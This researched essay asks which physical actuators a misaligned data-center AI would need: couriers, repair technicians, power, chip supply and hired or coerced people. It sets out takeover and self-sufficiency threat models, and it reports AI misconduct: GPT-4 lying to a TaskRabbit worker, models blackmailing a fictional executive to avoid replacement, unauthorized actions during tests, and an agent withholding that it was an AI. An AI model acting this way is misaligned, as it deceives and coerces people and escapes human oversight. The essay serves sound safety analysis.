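# Which physical actuators a misaligned data-center AI would depend on

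## What an actuator is and what depending on one means

A data-center AI is an AI system that runs as software on servers and has no body. It can write text, run code and send messages, but it needs an actuator to have a physical effect, such as lifting a box or opening a valve. Here, an actuator is a person, machine or service that turns a decision or signal into a physical change. Engineers use the word more narrowly, for the part of a machine that produces movement when it receives a control signal, such as an electric motor or a hydraulic piston. The signal carries little energy, and a separate supply powers the movement. Similarly, in the wider sense, the AI supplies the signal and a person or machine does the physical work.

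An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The question of actuators arises because the most capable AI systems have no bodies, so one that set out to do physical harm would have to act through something outside its own software. Researchers disagree about how much this would limit such a system.

Acting on matter is also harder to check and undo than acting on data. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI systems that act outside the chat window, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that sensors are noisy, instruments drift out of calibration, and materials spill, wear or react. A room, unlike a program, generally can't be restored from a saved copy of its state.

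### Things that move matter and things that only give access

Money, email accounts, passwords and software are intermediaries. Apart from shifting some electric charge in computers, they don't move matter themselves, but they give access to things that do. A payment can bring a courier to the door, and a password can open the control panel of a pump. Losing an intermediary is different from losing the thing it gives access to. Someone who loses a bank account can often find another way to pay the same courier, but without a courier or somebody else with hands and a vehicle, no amount of money will get a box to the next city.

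Saying that "the AI" does something tends to hide this chain. Zhu and Cai write an acting system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and credentials. E is the environment where its actions have consequences, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. In these terms, actuators belong to E. Intermediaries belong partly to H and partly to E, since the harness holds the password while the bank or web service that accepts it is part of the environment.

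### A parcel from Denver to Austin

Shippo, a company that sells shipping software, lets AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT compare carriers' rates and buy shipping labels. One of its examples is a two-pound package going from Denver to Austin. Suppose the sender picks the US Postal Service (USPS). The parcel's trip then goes roughly like this:

1. The sender asks the assistant for the cheapest rate. The assistant passes the request to Shippo's server through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The sender has already authorized the connection with a Shippo account.
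2. The assistant buys the label and the sender's account bears the charge. An AI application, a protocol, a server, an account and a payment have all played their part by now, and the box has not moved.
3. A printer puts the address and a barcode on paper, which makes it the first actuator in the chain. The sender packs the box and sticks the label on.
4. A postal worker collects the box, a driver takes it to a sorting center, and workers there unload it onto a conveyor belt.
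5. A scanner reads the barcode, and the sorting machine drops the box into a bin for its destination. One such system sorts 25,000 packages an hour, according to USPS's *Postal Facts*.
6. Austin is beyond the reach of a Denver hub's delivery trucks, so the box joins a bulk load to another hub. The Geography of Transport Systems' *The Hub-and-Spoke Structure of Parcel Carriers* describes the same pattern at FedEx and UPS, with trucks, trains or planes for the long leg depending on the destination. A driver or an aircrew takes it there.
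7. At the Austin end, more workers and more machines sort the box, first to a delivery area and then to a single route.
8. A letter carrier loads the vehicle, drives the route, takes the box to the door and scans it with a handheld device. The scan goes back through the tracking system, and the assistant can tell the sender that the box has arrived.

At least six people handle the box, probably more, and the sender meets at most one or two of them. None of the postal workers needs to know whether a person or an AI bought the label.

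The physical part is also the slow part. *Follow that package*, an older item on USPS Link, the Postal Service's employee news site, describes a Denver newspaper's video about an order of microwave popcorn from nearby Boulder. The popcorn took twenty hours to make a trip that takes about an hour by car. A postal worker collected it at 3 p.m., and it reached a sorting center three hours later. It was on the road again at 5:30 the next morning and got to the reporter's desk at 11.

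### Depending on others to act, and depending on them to keep running

An AI that buys a shipping label depends on couriers to deliver the parcel. This is dependence for action, which means needing an actuator to bring about a particular physical effect. The AI also needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and people who make repairs to keep its hardware running. This is dependence for upkeep, and it applies even to an AI that never tries to change anything outside its data center.

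The same worker can serve an AI for both action and upkeep. A courier might deliver a book to a customer in the morning and a replacement power supply to the data center in the afternoon. If the courier stays home, the customer waits for the book, and some server stays off. Losing an actuator for action removes one thing the AI can do, while losing upkeep removes everything, though perhaps not soon, because a data center with spare parts can go without deliveries for a while. An AI that didn't depend on people for upkeep would be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their supporting infrastructure could maintain and multiply themselves if no humans were left.

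### Necessary actuators and convenient ones

Knowing that an AI depends on an actuator is of little use unless we also know how easily and how soon a substitute could take over, and who would notice. The postal network is a good test case because it has been swapping people, machines and vehicles for one another for years.

People can do a parcel-sorting machine's work by hand, but more slowly. DHL's *Help with delivery issues* explains that when the carrier's sorting system cannot read a label, DHL may set the parcel aside for manual processing, which can delay it by several days. The USPS Office of Inspector General's 2026 audit, *Assessment of Postal Service's Network Changes*, reports that manual sorting handled 349 pieces per work hour in fiscal year 2025, while automated sorting of letters and large envelopes handled 5,819, nearly 17 times as many. That ratio is only a rough guide for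 parcels, which are bulkier than letters and go through different machines.

Planes are a second case. The Postal Service has moved mail from aircraft to trucks, and the USPS Office of Inspector General found that its yearly spending on air transport fell from $3.6 billion in 2021 to $2.0 billion in 2025. The switch meant slower delivery, and in 2022 the Postal Service extended the delivery window for First-Class mail and packages from one to three days to as many as five. Performance declined over the same period, especially for rural communities, so many people noticed the substitution. Whether an actuator is necessary depends on the effect and the deadline, since a letter that can take five days doesn't need a plane but one that has to cross the country overnight still does.

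Sometimes a law blocks a substitute that is otherwise available. Private carriers compete with the Postal Service for parcels, but according to the *U.S. Postal Service Primer* (2025) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, federal law gives the Postal Service a monopoly on delivering letters and on access to mailboxes. Any courier is physically able to put a letter in a mailbox, but couriers don't because they obey the law or expect postal inspectors to enforce it. A misaligned AI might not care about the law, but the law would still restrict it to some degree through the people it would have to recruit and the people who might catch them.

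An AI can depend on a class of actuators, such as couriers, even if each member of the class is replaceable. Amazon counts more than 275,000 drivers in its delivery partner program alone, and an AI that lost the services of one would hardly be affected. If all of them and their counterparts elsewhere stopped work, its parcels would not be delivered.

Whole classes of actuators can become replaceable too. Supply Chain Dive (2026), a trade publication, reports that 68.5% of UPS's US volume went through buildings with automation at the end of the second quarter of 2026, up from 64% a year earlier. UPS is also eliminating nearly 78,000 operational positions over 2025 and 2026, but its finance chief links those cuts to a deliberate reduction in deliveries for Amazon, so the number does not measure how many people machines have replaced. The equipment unloads trailers and moves packages inside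 buildings, but does not deliver them to customers' doors. Still, people may stop being necessary for a step they are needed for now, so any claim that they are necessary should include a date.

A step can also matter because nearly everything goes through it. A chokepoint is a step that many routes to an effect must pass through and that few parties operate, so someone can watch it or close it. The two ends of a parcel network are too spread out to be chokepoints. UPS had about 1.6 million shipping customers, 10.7 million delivery recipients and 125,000 vehicles in 2025. Traffic is more concentrated in the middle, where DHL Group (2024) reported handling 6.3 million parcels a day in Germany through 38 sites, or about 166,000 per site. But those sites are a chokepoint only for DHL's parcels, and a sender can avoid them by switching to another carrier.

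A check at a chokepoint can catch only what the equipment there measures. The US Postal Service uses its package machines to detect missing postage, and reports collecting $114 million that way in 2023. That check would not stop a parcel that had the right postage but was sent for a harmful purpose. A chokepoint can also be something other than an actuator, such as a payment network. If a few companies run the network and most purchases go through it, cutting off a customer prevents that customer from hiring a great many couriers.

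### Actuators that an AI is given, buys or takes

Operators deliberately give AI systems control of some actuators. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared driver (software that translates between a computer and a device) that lets AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) run microscopes, robotic arms and other laboratory and factory equipment. Its basic commands are "read", which uses the device only as a sensor, for example to fetch a temperature, and "write", which uses it as an actuator, for example to set one. The driver also gives the agent a file that lists what it can adjust on the device and which safety limits apply.

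An AI given control of an actuator in this way can still depend on people. When protein samples foamed during tests at the drug company Genentech, Claude treated the errors as software bugs until researchers guided it to recognize a physical failure, which only a physical correction could fix. Anthropic acknowledges that the standard does not yet work with equipment that lacks a programming interface.

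Other actuators are for sale to anyone, like the Postal Service's delivery to Austin. Zhu and Cai describe an online marketplace where an AI agent can search for people, post a job, accept an applicant and release the payment. They note that an agent can get past the technical limits on its own software by buying somebody's physical presence this way.

The remaining actuators are those an AI could reach only without permission, such as a pump whose controls it has no authority to use. AI systems do sometimes act without permission. Zhu and Cai cite an incident report about unreleased models that took unauthorized actions on the live internet during tests, which the testers deliberately ran without cyber safeguards. They take the report as evidence that boundaries failed in those tests, and don't infer from it how often this happens in ordinary use. An AI that breaks into a computer has gained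 only an intermediary, and still needs an actuator that the computer can control.

The modes of access can overlap. The sender in Denver gave the assistant an account, and the assistant used it to buy a courier's labor. Permission can also be unclear. Zhu and Cai give the example of "Handle my travel", an instruction that sets no spending limit, and they warn against concluding that a system may do something because it technically can. A misaligned AI could also do harm with an actuator it had full permission to use. The mode of access mainly affects whether the operator, a seller, or whoever guards the machine has a chance to notice and refuse.

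### The five classes

People can do almost any physical task, and they may do it for an AI because it pays, persuades or misleads them. Payment systems are intermediaries, included because they give access to nearly every actuator that is for sale. Laboratories run physical experiments to order, and cloud labs, which are largely automated, take those orders remotely. Industrial control systems are the computers, sensors and controllers that run physical equipment such as power grids, water works and factories. Robots, along with vehicles and weapons that software can steer, are the closest thing to a body that a data-center AI could have.

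## The people and supplies that keep a data center running

A data center would miss some workers within hours and others only after months or years. If the cooling plant fails, someone has to restart it the same evening, but a copper mine could close for a year before any server hall was affected. An AI could therefore run without people only until the first essential system or supply failed.

### Hands on site

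Meta published an unusually full record of failures during the training of Llama 3 405B, a language model it released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing in AI). Meta had planned 47 of these, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

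The Llama 3 run had 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips, which is 6.1 times as large, would have about 47 a day, or one every half hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, cites a similar estimate. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, even if each network link lasted five years on average, link failures alone would interrupt a cluster of 100,000 GPUs within half an hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.

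Newer measurements show both lower and higher failure rates than the Llama 3 run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, down from about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run, assuming eight GPUs to a server. But the paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day, nearly three times what the rate on the smaller cluster would predict. Some of the gap may come from the network, because a cluster that large has to span several buildings. Given this range, 47 a day looks like a middling figure rather than a worst case.

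Most of these interruptions don't need a person on site. In the Llama 3 run, automation handled all but three without significant manual work. A single fault stops the whole job because the chips train in lockstep, but software can find the bad server, bring in a standby and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, so that a failure stops only its own group. In their tests on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. Failures should disrupt an AI even less once it has finished training, since its copies can run on separate sets of servers.

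The automation fails to handle some faults. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines that were producing wrong numbers, sometimes without an error message. Engineers took several hours to several days to find the causes.

A restart also leaves the broken server in its rack. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a paper from Microsoft Research, explain that people do most physical repairs by hand. Software opens a ticket, and a skilled technician usually finishes the repair within days, or within hours if it is urgent. For a bad network link, the technician first unplugs the transceiver (the part that turns electrical signals into light), waits a few seconds and plugs it back in, which works surprisingly often. If it doesn't, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fiber, because a speck of dirt can make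 a link drop in and out. If the link still fails, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the switch or network card. Repairs can also cause new faults, since moving one cable may disturb its neighbors.

### Robots that do some of the repairs

Hong and colleagues built two prototype robots for these jobs. One has an arm that pushes gently between cables to grip a transceiver. The other takes the transceiver and fiber apart, cleans and inspects them, and puts them back together in a few minutes, calling for a human if the parts still fail inspection. The researchers rate data centers on a scale from Level 0, where technicians do everything, to Level 4, where every repair happens without supervision. They worked mainly on Levels 1 and 2, where a technician operates or supervises the machines, and wrote in 2024 that running a whole data center this way was "many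 years away".

Other companies have since started similar work. SoftBank (2025) developed a cable-free server rack so that a robot can install or replace a server by pushing it into place. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google has tested robots for managing hard drives and equipment, and is interested in using them on GPU racks, which are much heavier than ordinary ones. Microsoft Research says its robots can now handle transceivers and cables autonomously and can clean and install fiber. The robot dogs that Fortune (2026) describes at American data centers patrol the sites, so they might find a fault but wouldn't fix it.

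SoftBank's approach suggests that robots may not need a technician's dexterity if the equipment is redesigned for robots. But someone would first have to rebuild the data halls, and the robots would also need maintenance.

Proposed data centers in orbit would still depend on people and supplies, even though nobody could walk in to make repairs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes robotic servicing as the normal way to do repairs, but it also allows for replacing roughly three to four metric tons of hardware per megawatt each year. At gigawatt scale, the plan includes warehouses, repair facilities and technical personnel.

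### Cooling

Cooling can run unattended for long periods, but there is little time to act when it stops. On August 30, 2023, the voltage dipped on a power line serving Microsoft's cloud data center near Sydney. All five operating chillers, the machines that remove heat from the halls, went into a fault state, and only one standby unit worked, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The staff followed their emergency procedure but couldn't restart the chillers.

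According to Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), the power dip came at 8:41 UTC (early evening in Sydney), and by 11:34, less than three hours later, Microsoft had decided to shut down equipment in two halls. Information Age reports that temperatures had kept rising and that the shutdown protected the data and hardware. Another nine hours passed before nearly all the database servers were back. Microsoft said its night team of three was too small to restart the chillers in time on a campus of that size, and temporarily increased the team to seven.

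This is one outage at one site, and a hall full of AI hardware might have less time before it overheats. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that about one in seven operators had some racks drawing 50 kilowatts or more, though 4 to 5 kilowatts was still the most common level. A 50-kilowatt rack gives off ten times as much heat as a 5-kilowatt rack.

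### Electricity

Even with staff in place, the operators whom Donnellan and colleagues surveyed in spring 2026 named power as the top cause of their impactful outages. The researchers also list falling grid reliability among the industry's constraints. More than half of the operators struggled to find qualified candidates for open jobs. But fewer than half had suffered an outage in the previous three years, so a well-staffed site can go a long time without one.

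Besides its own electricians, a data center depends on the people who run power plants, balance the grid and repair power lines. AI training can make the grid harder to balance. During the Llama 3 training run, tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes started or paused together, which made the data center's power demand instantly rise or fall by tens of megawatts.

People disagree about how long the grid would last without its staff. Those who think an AI could manage without them point out that solar panels need no operator, and suggest that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run unattended for weeks or months. But running power plants don't guarantee a working grid, since supply has to keep matching demand and a storm can bring down a line at any time. No country has tested this by leaving its grid unattended. Backup generators can cover an outage only until they run out of fuel or break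 down.

### Spare parts

Even with power and cooling, the hardware wears out. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience with its AI clusters, where hardware failure rates were 2% to 5% a month and the vendor had to repair many of the faults.

If nobody made repairs and machines kept failing at those rates, half of them would be out of action after about 14 months at the higher rate, or just under three years at the lower. These estimates are rough. *From Detection to Recovery* notes that operators also remove some machines that aren't broken, as a precaution or because they run slowly, so the real decline could be slower. It could also be faster, because some parts serve many servers, and a failed switch can cut off a whole row of healthy machines.

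A stock of spare parts would lengthen these times if something could install the parts. Supplies are a growing worry even in normal operation. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, the share of operators whose management is very concerned about supply chain disruption rose by eight percentage points in a year.

### Chip plants, mines and transport

New chips matter less to a running data center than to a growing one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. That is roughly the longest a center could run on the chips it has, and IBM's failure rates suggest that much of the hardware would fail sooner. If chip production stopped, existing AI systems would keep working, but the stock of hardware would shrink as chips failed.

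Making replacement parts requires a long chain of specialists. Globaia's map of the AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished services, lists 109 critical stages in 15 countries. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Constructing new buildings requires a different workforce. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists electricians, pipefitters, welders and heating and cooling technicians among the workers needed to wire and cool a data center.

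The supply chain starts with mines and refineries. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) cites projections that by 2030 data centers will need more than half a million metric tons of copper and 75,000 tons of silicon a year. That is about 2% of world demand for each, but for gallium the share could exceed 10%. China refines 80% to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, and in 2023 it restricted gallium exports, which shows that supply can tighten even when no equipment fails. The chain also needs drivers, ship crews and port workers to move ore and parts. If they all stopped work, a data center with a full storeroom could keep running for months by using up its stock.

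### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) counts an AI as self-sufficient only if it can maintain itself and keep multiplying indefinitely. Robots would first have to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips. Once better software had fit as many copies as possible onto the existing hardware, the robots would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch new chips and build buildings to house them.

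The test also covers what people have deployed, not only what AI could do. An AI that could run a power plant through robots isn't self-sufficient if humans still run all the plants. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work quickly once the technology allows it, with regulation and physical bottlenecks adding at most a couple of years. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

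In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra breaks the path into stages. Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when removing every human would no longer cut output to zero. Farming hasn't reached it, because tractors can't grow crops without farmers. "Parity" comes when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the humans, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the humans. She applies this scale separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. She expects research to reach these stages first. After that, she thinks, progress in production would mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough actuators for it to use.

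### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

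Part of the disagreement is about whether today's humanoid robots are limited more by their hardware or their software. Lee thinks the hardware falls well short, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger problem, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make robots useful without a new generation of hardware. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to collect training data on touch, along with the usual reply that other sensors might compensate, as lidar does for cars that can't see as well as people.

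Lee puts as much weight on repair costs. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He gives the example of Starship's sidewalk robots, which deliver lunch and already worked well when he saw them six years earlier. He expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't, and he can't say exactly why. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate from the trend if good robots appeared and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he doesn't think reliability improves predictably. Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations years before they were ready to drive alone, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

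Chip plants also depend on tacit knowledge, skills that people have but haven't written down. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies have a strong profit motive to train AI on this work, since chip production already limits them. Cotra also argues that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

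Lee questioned how much automation would speed up a chip plant, but agreed that being able to build more plants would be profitable. Cotra's argument about incentives is convincing for work that is a bottleneck in chip production, but weaker for the thousands of ordinary inputs further up the chain. Collier raised this point, and Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would take over those jobs together. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on such robots arriving.

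She doesn't rely on them completely. An AI much smarter than people might direct laboratory work toward small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, and skip humanoid robots. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades. This may be the hardest part of the disagreement to settle, because there is no production trend to follow.

### How many people AI needs

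Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, but nobody in the debate had a headcount. Globaia's map counts stages of production rather than people. The number also depends on where one draws the line, such as whether to include the people who provide food and housing for the electricians who keep the power on.

A fully self-sufficient AI population would need no people, but Cotra thinks earlier milestones will probably matter more for policy. Before then, it might need a million people, ten thousand, or one thousand. Their skills matter too. A thousand chip engineers are hard to replace, but an AI could use cameras and earpieces to direct a thousand untrained people.

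Lee thinks a society that worked like this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He doesn't believe a thousand people would be enough, even with millions of robots, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a human for 1% of the work, someone has to be in Chile. He estimates that such a society would need tens of millions of people, though he wasn't sure of the exact number.

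Cotra cares how many people an AI would need because their cooperation would be easier to secure if there were fewer of them. Tens of millions of workers in many countries are very hard to coerce or recruit, and a strike or refusal by any large group of them would have noticeable effects. Once a few thousand or a few hundred people are enough, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could keep the AI going. The risk would therefore rise well before the number reached zero. Cotra also thinks AI systems might take over and stay in control while they still needed people for physical work.

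Both would watch humanoid robots, which Lee calls the "canary in the coal mine". He would track how many there are, what they can do, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. If they became cheap and reliable, he would move his dates earlier even if their hands stayed poor, since people could fit the world's machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but produced few humanoids, he would conclude that factories still needed a person beside each specialized machine.

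Cotra would plot the quality of robot hands and the rate of humanoid production, and check whether general-purpose robotics keeps improving. If she saw no progress there within two or three years, she would push her dates back, at least for the robot route. Above all, she wants someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people it needs. That count would reflect automation of any kind, including the specialized machines that Lee expects to do most of the work.

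### Whether an AI could survive killing everyone

In 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that an AI which did this to a society like today's would probably doom itself too. Its electricity comes from a grid that people run, its chips wear out, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them is in engineers' heads. The argument applies to AI with long-term goals. An AI without them might not care whether it survived, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

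AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI might work out how to do all of this by itself, but says it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. It could practice first, but people are much more likely to notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid than one that is hiding its intentions. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the AI would need all the relevant workers, and they are spread across the world.

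Critics answer that the AI wouldn't have to save the whole economy. They think it could rebuild from a small base, perhaps one working site with its own power and stored supplies, and would have planned for this instead of letting the grid crash. They add that it would need far less electricity with no people left to serve. One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it never considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions.

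The argument from dependence is weaker if the AI only needs to last long enough to rebuild. At IBM's failure rates, a site would still have half its machines after one to three years, and an AI could do a lot of research in that time. But this assumes that the cooling and power keep working. The Sydney data center lost its cooling after one dip in voltage, and three people tried to restart it by hand. A small base would need robots that could do that job on the first day, and then do thousands of others, including repairing themselves, before the spares ran out. Microsoft's prototype robots in 2024 could reseat and clean a transceiver, but they still needed a technician when the cleaning failed.

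## People who are hired, persuaded or misled into acting

Unlike a motor, a person can refuse a task, do it badly on purpose or report it. How likely they are to do so depends on what they know about the task and what they would lose by stopping.

### What different workers know

Employees usually learn a lot about their employer just by turning up every week. They see how one instruction fits with the next, and they can compare notes with colleagues. They can refuse a single instruction without quitting, and can often complain to someone other than the boss, such as a union or a labor inspector. But they also need the wages, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

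A gig worker might photograph a building for a few dollars and never learn why anyone wanted the picture. The worker would lose little by refusing, but someone who sees nothing wrong with the task has no reason to refuse or report it.

A sympathizer knows the purpose, or thinks so, and agrees with it. Cotra's "willing defectors" would be sympathizers. They are unlikely to refuse, so noticing the plan falls mostly to the people around them. In 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it had encouraged him. A London court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. He had formed his plan before he started using the app, so the chatbot didn't recruit him.

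A coerced person knows something is wrong and wants to get out, but is under threat. Large-scale coercion usually takes guards. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. An AI with no guards would need threats that work from a distance, such as blackmail. In office simulations Anthropic built in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. A real blackmail victim can still go to the police, though many would be afraid to.

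People can also move between these positions. For example, a gig worker who figures out the purpose of a job halfway through has to decide whether to continue.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI misleading a worker dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing a pre-release version of GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

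GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher browsed for it and gave it some hints. The test showed little about whether the model could have hired anyone alone. It showed more about the worker, who suspected that the client was an AI and asked, but could not check the answer.

### RentAHuman in its first two weeks

RentAHuman, a marketplace for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 listings that were public on February 20. The median pay was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of the listings offered less than $10.

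Ninety-nine of the listings, or 32.7%, came in through programmatic channels. The site's API (an interface that other programs can use) accounted for 52, and the Model Context Protocol, the same standard that connects AI assistants to Shippo, accounted for 47. A person can write a script that posts jobs, or tell an assistant exactly what to post, and Mehta and Deshkumar are clear that the channel doesn't establish whether an AI was behind a job.

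Another possible sign of automation was an account that posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three names, one of which was "Claude". Nobody types job advertisements that fast, but somebody could have written them beforehand and had a script post them. The share of automated posting could also be higher than 32.7%, because software can operate an ordinary web browser and look like a human visitor. RentAHuman's own label for the type of requester did not help identify automated posts, because it was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels.

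Very few of the jobs seem to have led to a hire. A single listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total. The paper states that 295 of the listings were at least partly filled, but it also counts only 85 with the status of assigned, completed or partially filled. Its breakdown of the 295 makes sense only if they are places rather than listings, which would mean that about 2.4% of places were filled. Another table in the paper gives the rate as 0.8%.

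Workers were plentiful. The paper's counts by channel add up to 29,953 applications, though a total of 50,953 appears elsewhere in its text. Even the lower figure is about a hundred applications for every filled place. Applying takes little effort and doesn't prove that someone would have turned up. But the median listing drew 29 applications, so a requester refused by one worker would often have had dozens of others to ask.

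Some of the listings were plainly abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted them into account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, bypassing login checks, and referral fraud. The category counts add up to 35, but they counted 51 abuse cases in their later test of screening rules, so the total is uncertain.

Some cases were ambiguous. An account named "Clawdia" asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Both coders marked the request as security-relevant, but it may have been a joke or a treat for a friend. A worker deciding whether to accept would have had the same doubt and less time to think about it.

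### RentAHuman in May

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), an MIT study, collected listings again on May 31. Removing advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything left 779 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people read each listing, and a third settled their disagreements.

Of the listings, 378 (48.5%) involved physical action. In the February study, 91.7% of the listings allowed remote work. These figures are compatible because a job that people can do from anywhere may still require them to go outside and photograph a street.

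Requesters asked for a photo as proof in 37.1% of the 779 listings, for something that identified the worker in 30.9% and for evidence of the worker's location in 10.7%. A requester who can't be there in person needs evidence like this to know whether the work happened, and this would apply to an AI as much as to a person in another country. The same evidence could help an investigator if the worker or the platform kept a copy.

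Only 72 of the listings were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, while 676 were labeled "human" and 31 "other". Requesters or platforms supply these labels, which don't show who designed or supervised a task. The 72 listings came from 20 display names, and one name accounted for half of those listings. The same name also appeared on 13 listings labeled "human".

The listings with an agent or bot label asked for physical action more often than those with a human label (75.0% against 44.7%). The difference is consistent with AIs using the site to hire people for physical work they can't do themselves, but 30 of the 72 agent or bot listings were research fieldwork, and so few requesters were involved that one or two could account for much of the difference. YeckehZaare treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new data. The study looked only at what listings asked for, and requesters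 had already cancelled 404 of the 779, so it can't show how many people did the work.

The two studies together also don't show whether AI requesters became more common between February and May. The February figure of 32.7% is based on how listings reached the site, while the May figure of 72 is a count of labels. The May study would have put all 99 of February's programmatic listings in its "human" column.

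### Luna hires a staff

A shop in San Francisco offers better evidence about an AI that manages people, and the AI's identity is not in doubt. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a store on Union Street. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, a payment card, internet access and $100,000, and told it to turn a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) gives April 10 as the opening date. Luna can't put goods on shelves, unlock the door or stop a shoplifter, so it needed people from the start.

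Luna, an AI store manager, found contractors and painters, posted jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, some applicants received an offer after one call of five to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront in San Francisco, apparently after getting stuck near the top of an alphabetical location menu.

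Luna, an AI agent, sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna was just trying to fill the positions it had been assigned, and an ordinary recruiter with an awkward fact to disclose might give the same reason, as might a misaligned AI.

Luna ended up with three employees, all of whom took the job knowing that their boss was an AI. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that one of them, Felix Johnson, negotiated his pay up from $21 to $24 an hour. He worried about the technology but wanted the experience, and he later persuaded Luna to let local artists show their paintings in the store.

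The day after the opening, Luna lost track of the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask if somebody could come in. Later in April, its scheduling mistakes closed the store for three days. It also decided on a whim not to staff a busy weekend as planned, but reversed the decision after talking with the employees.

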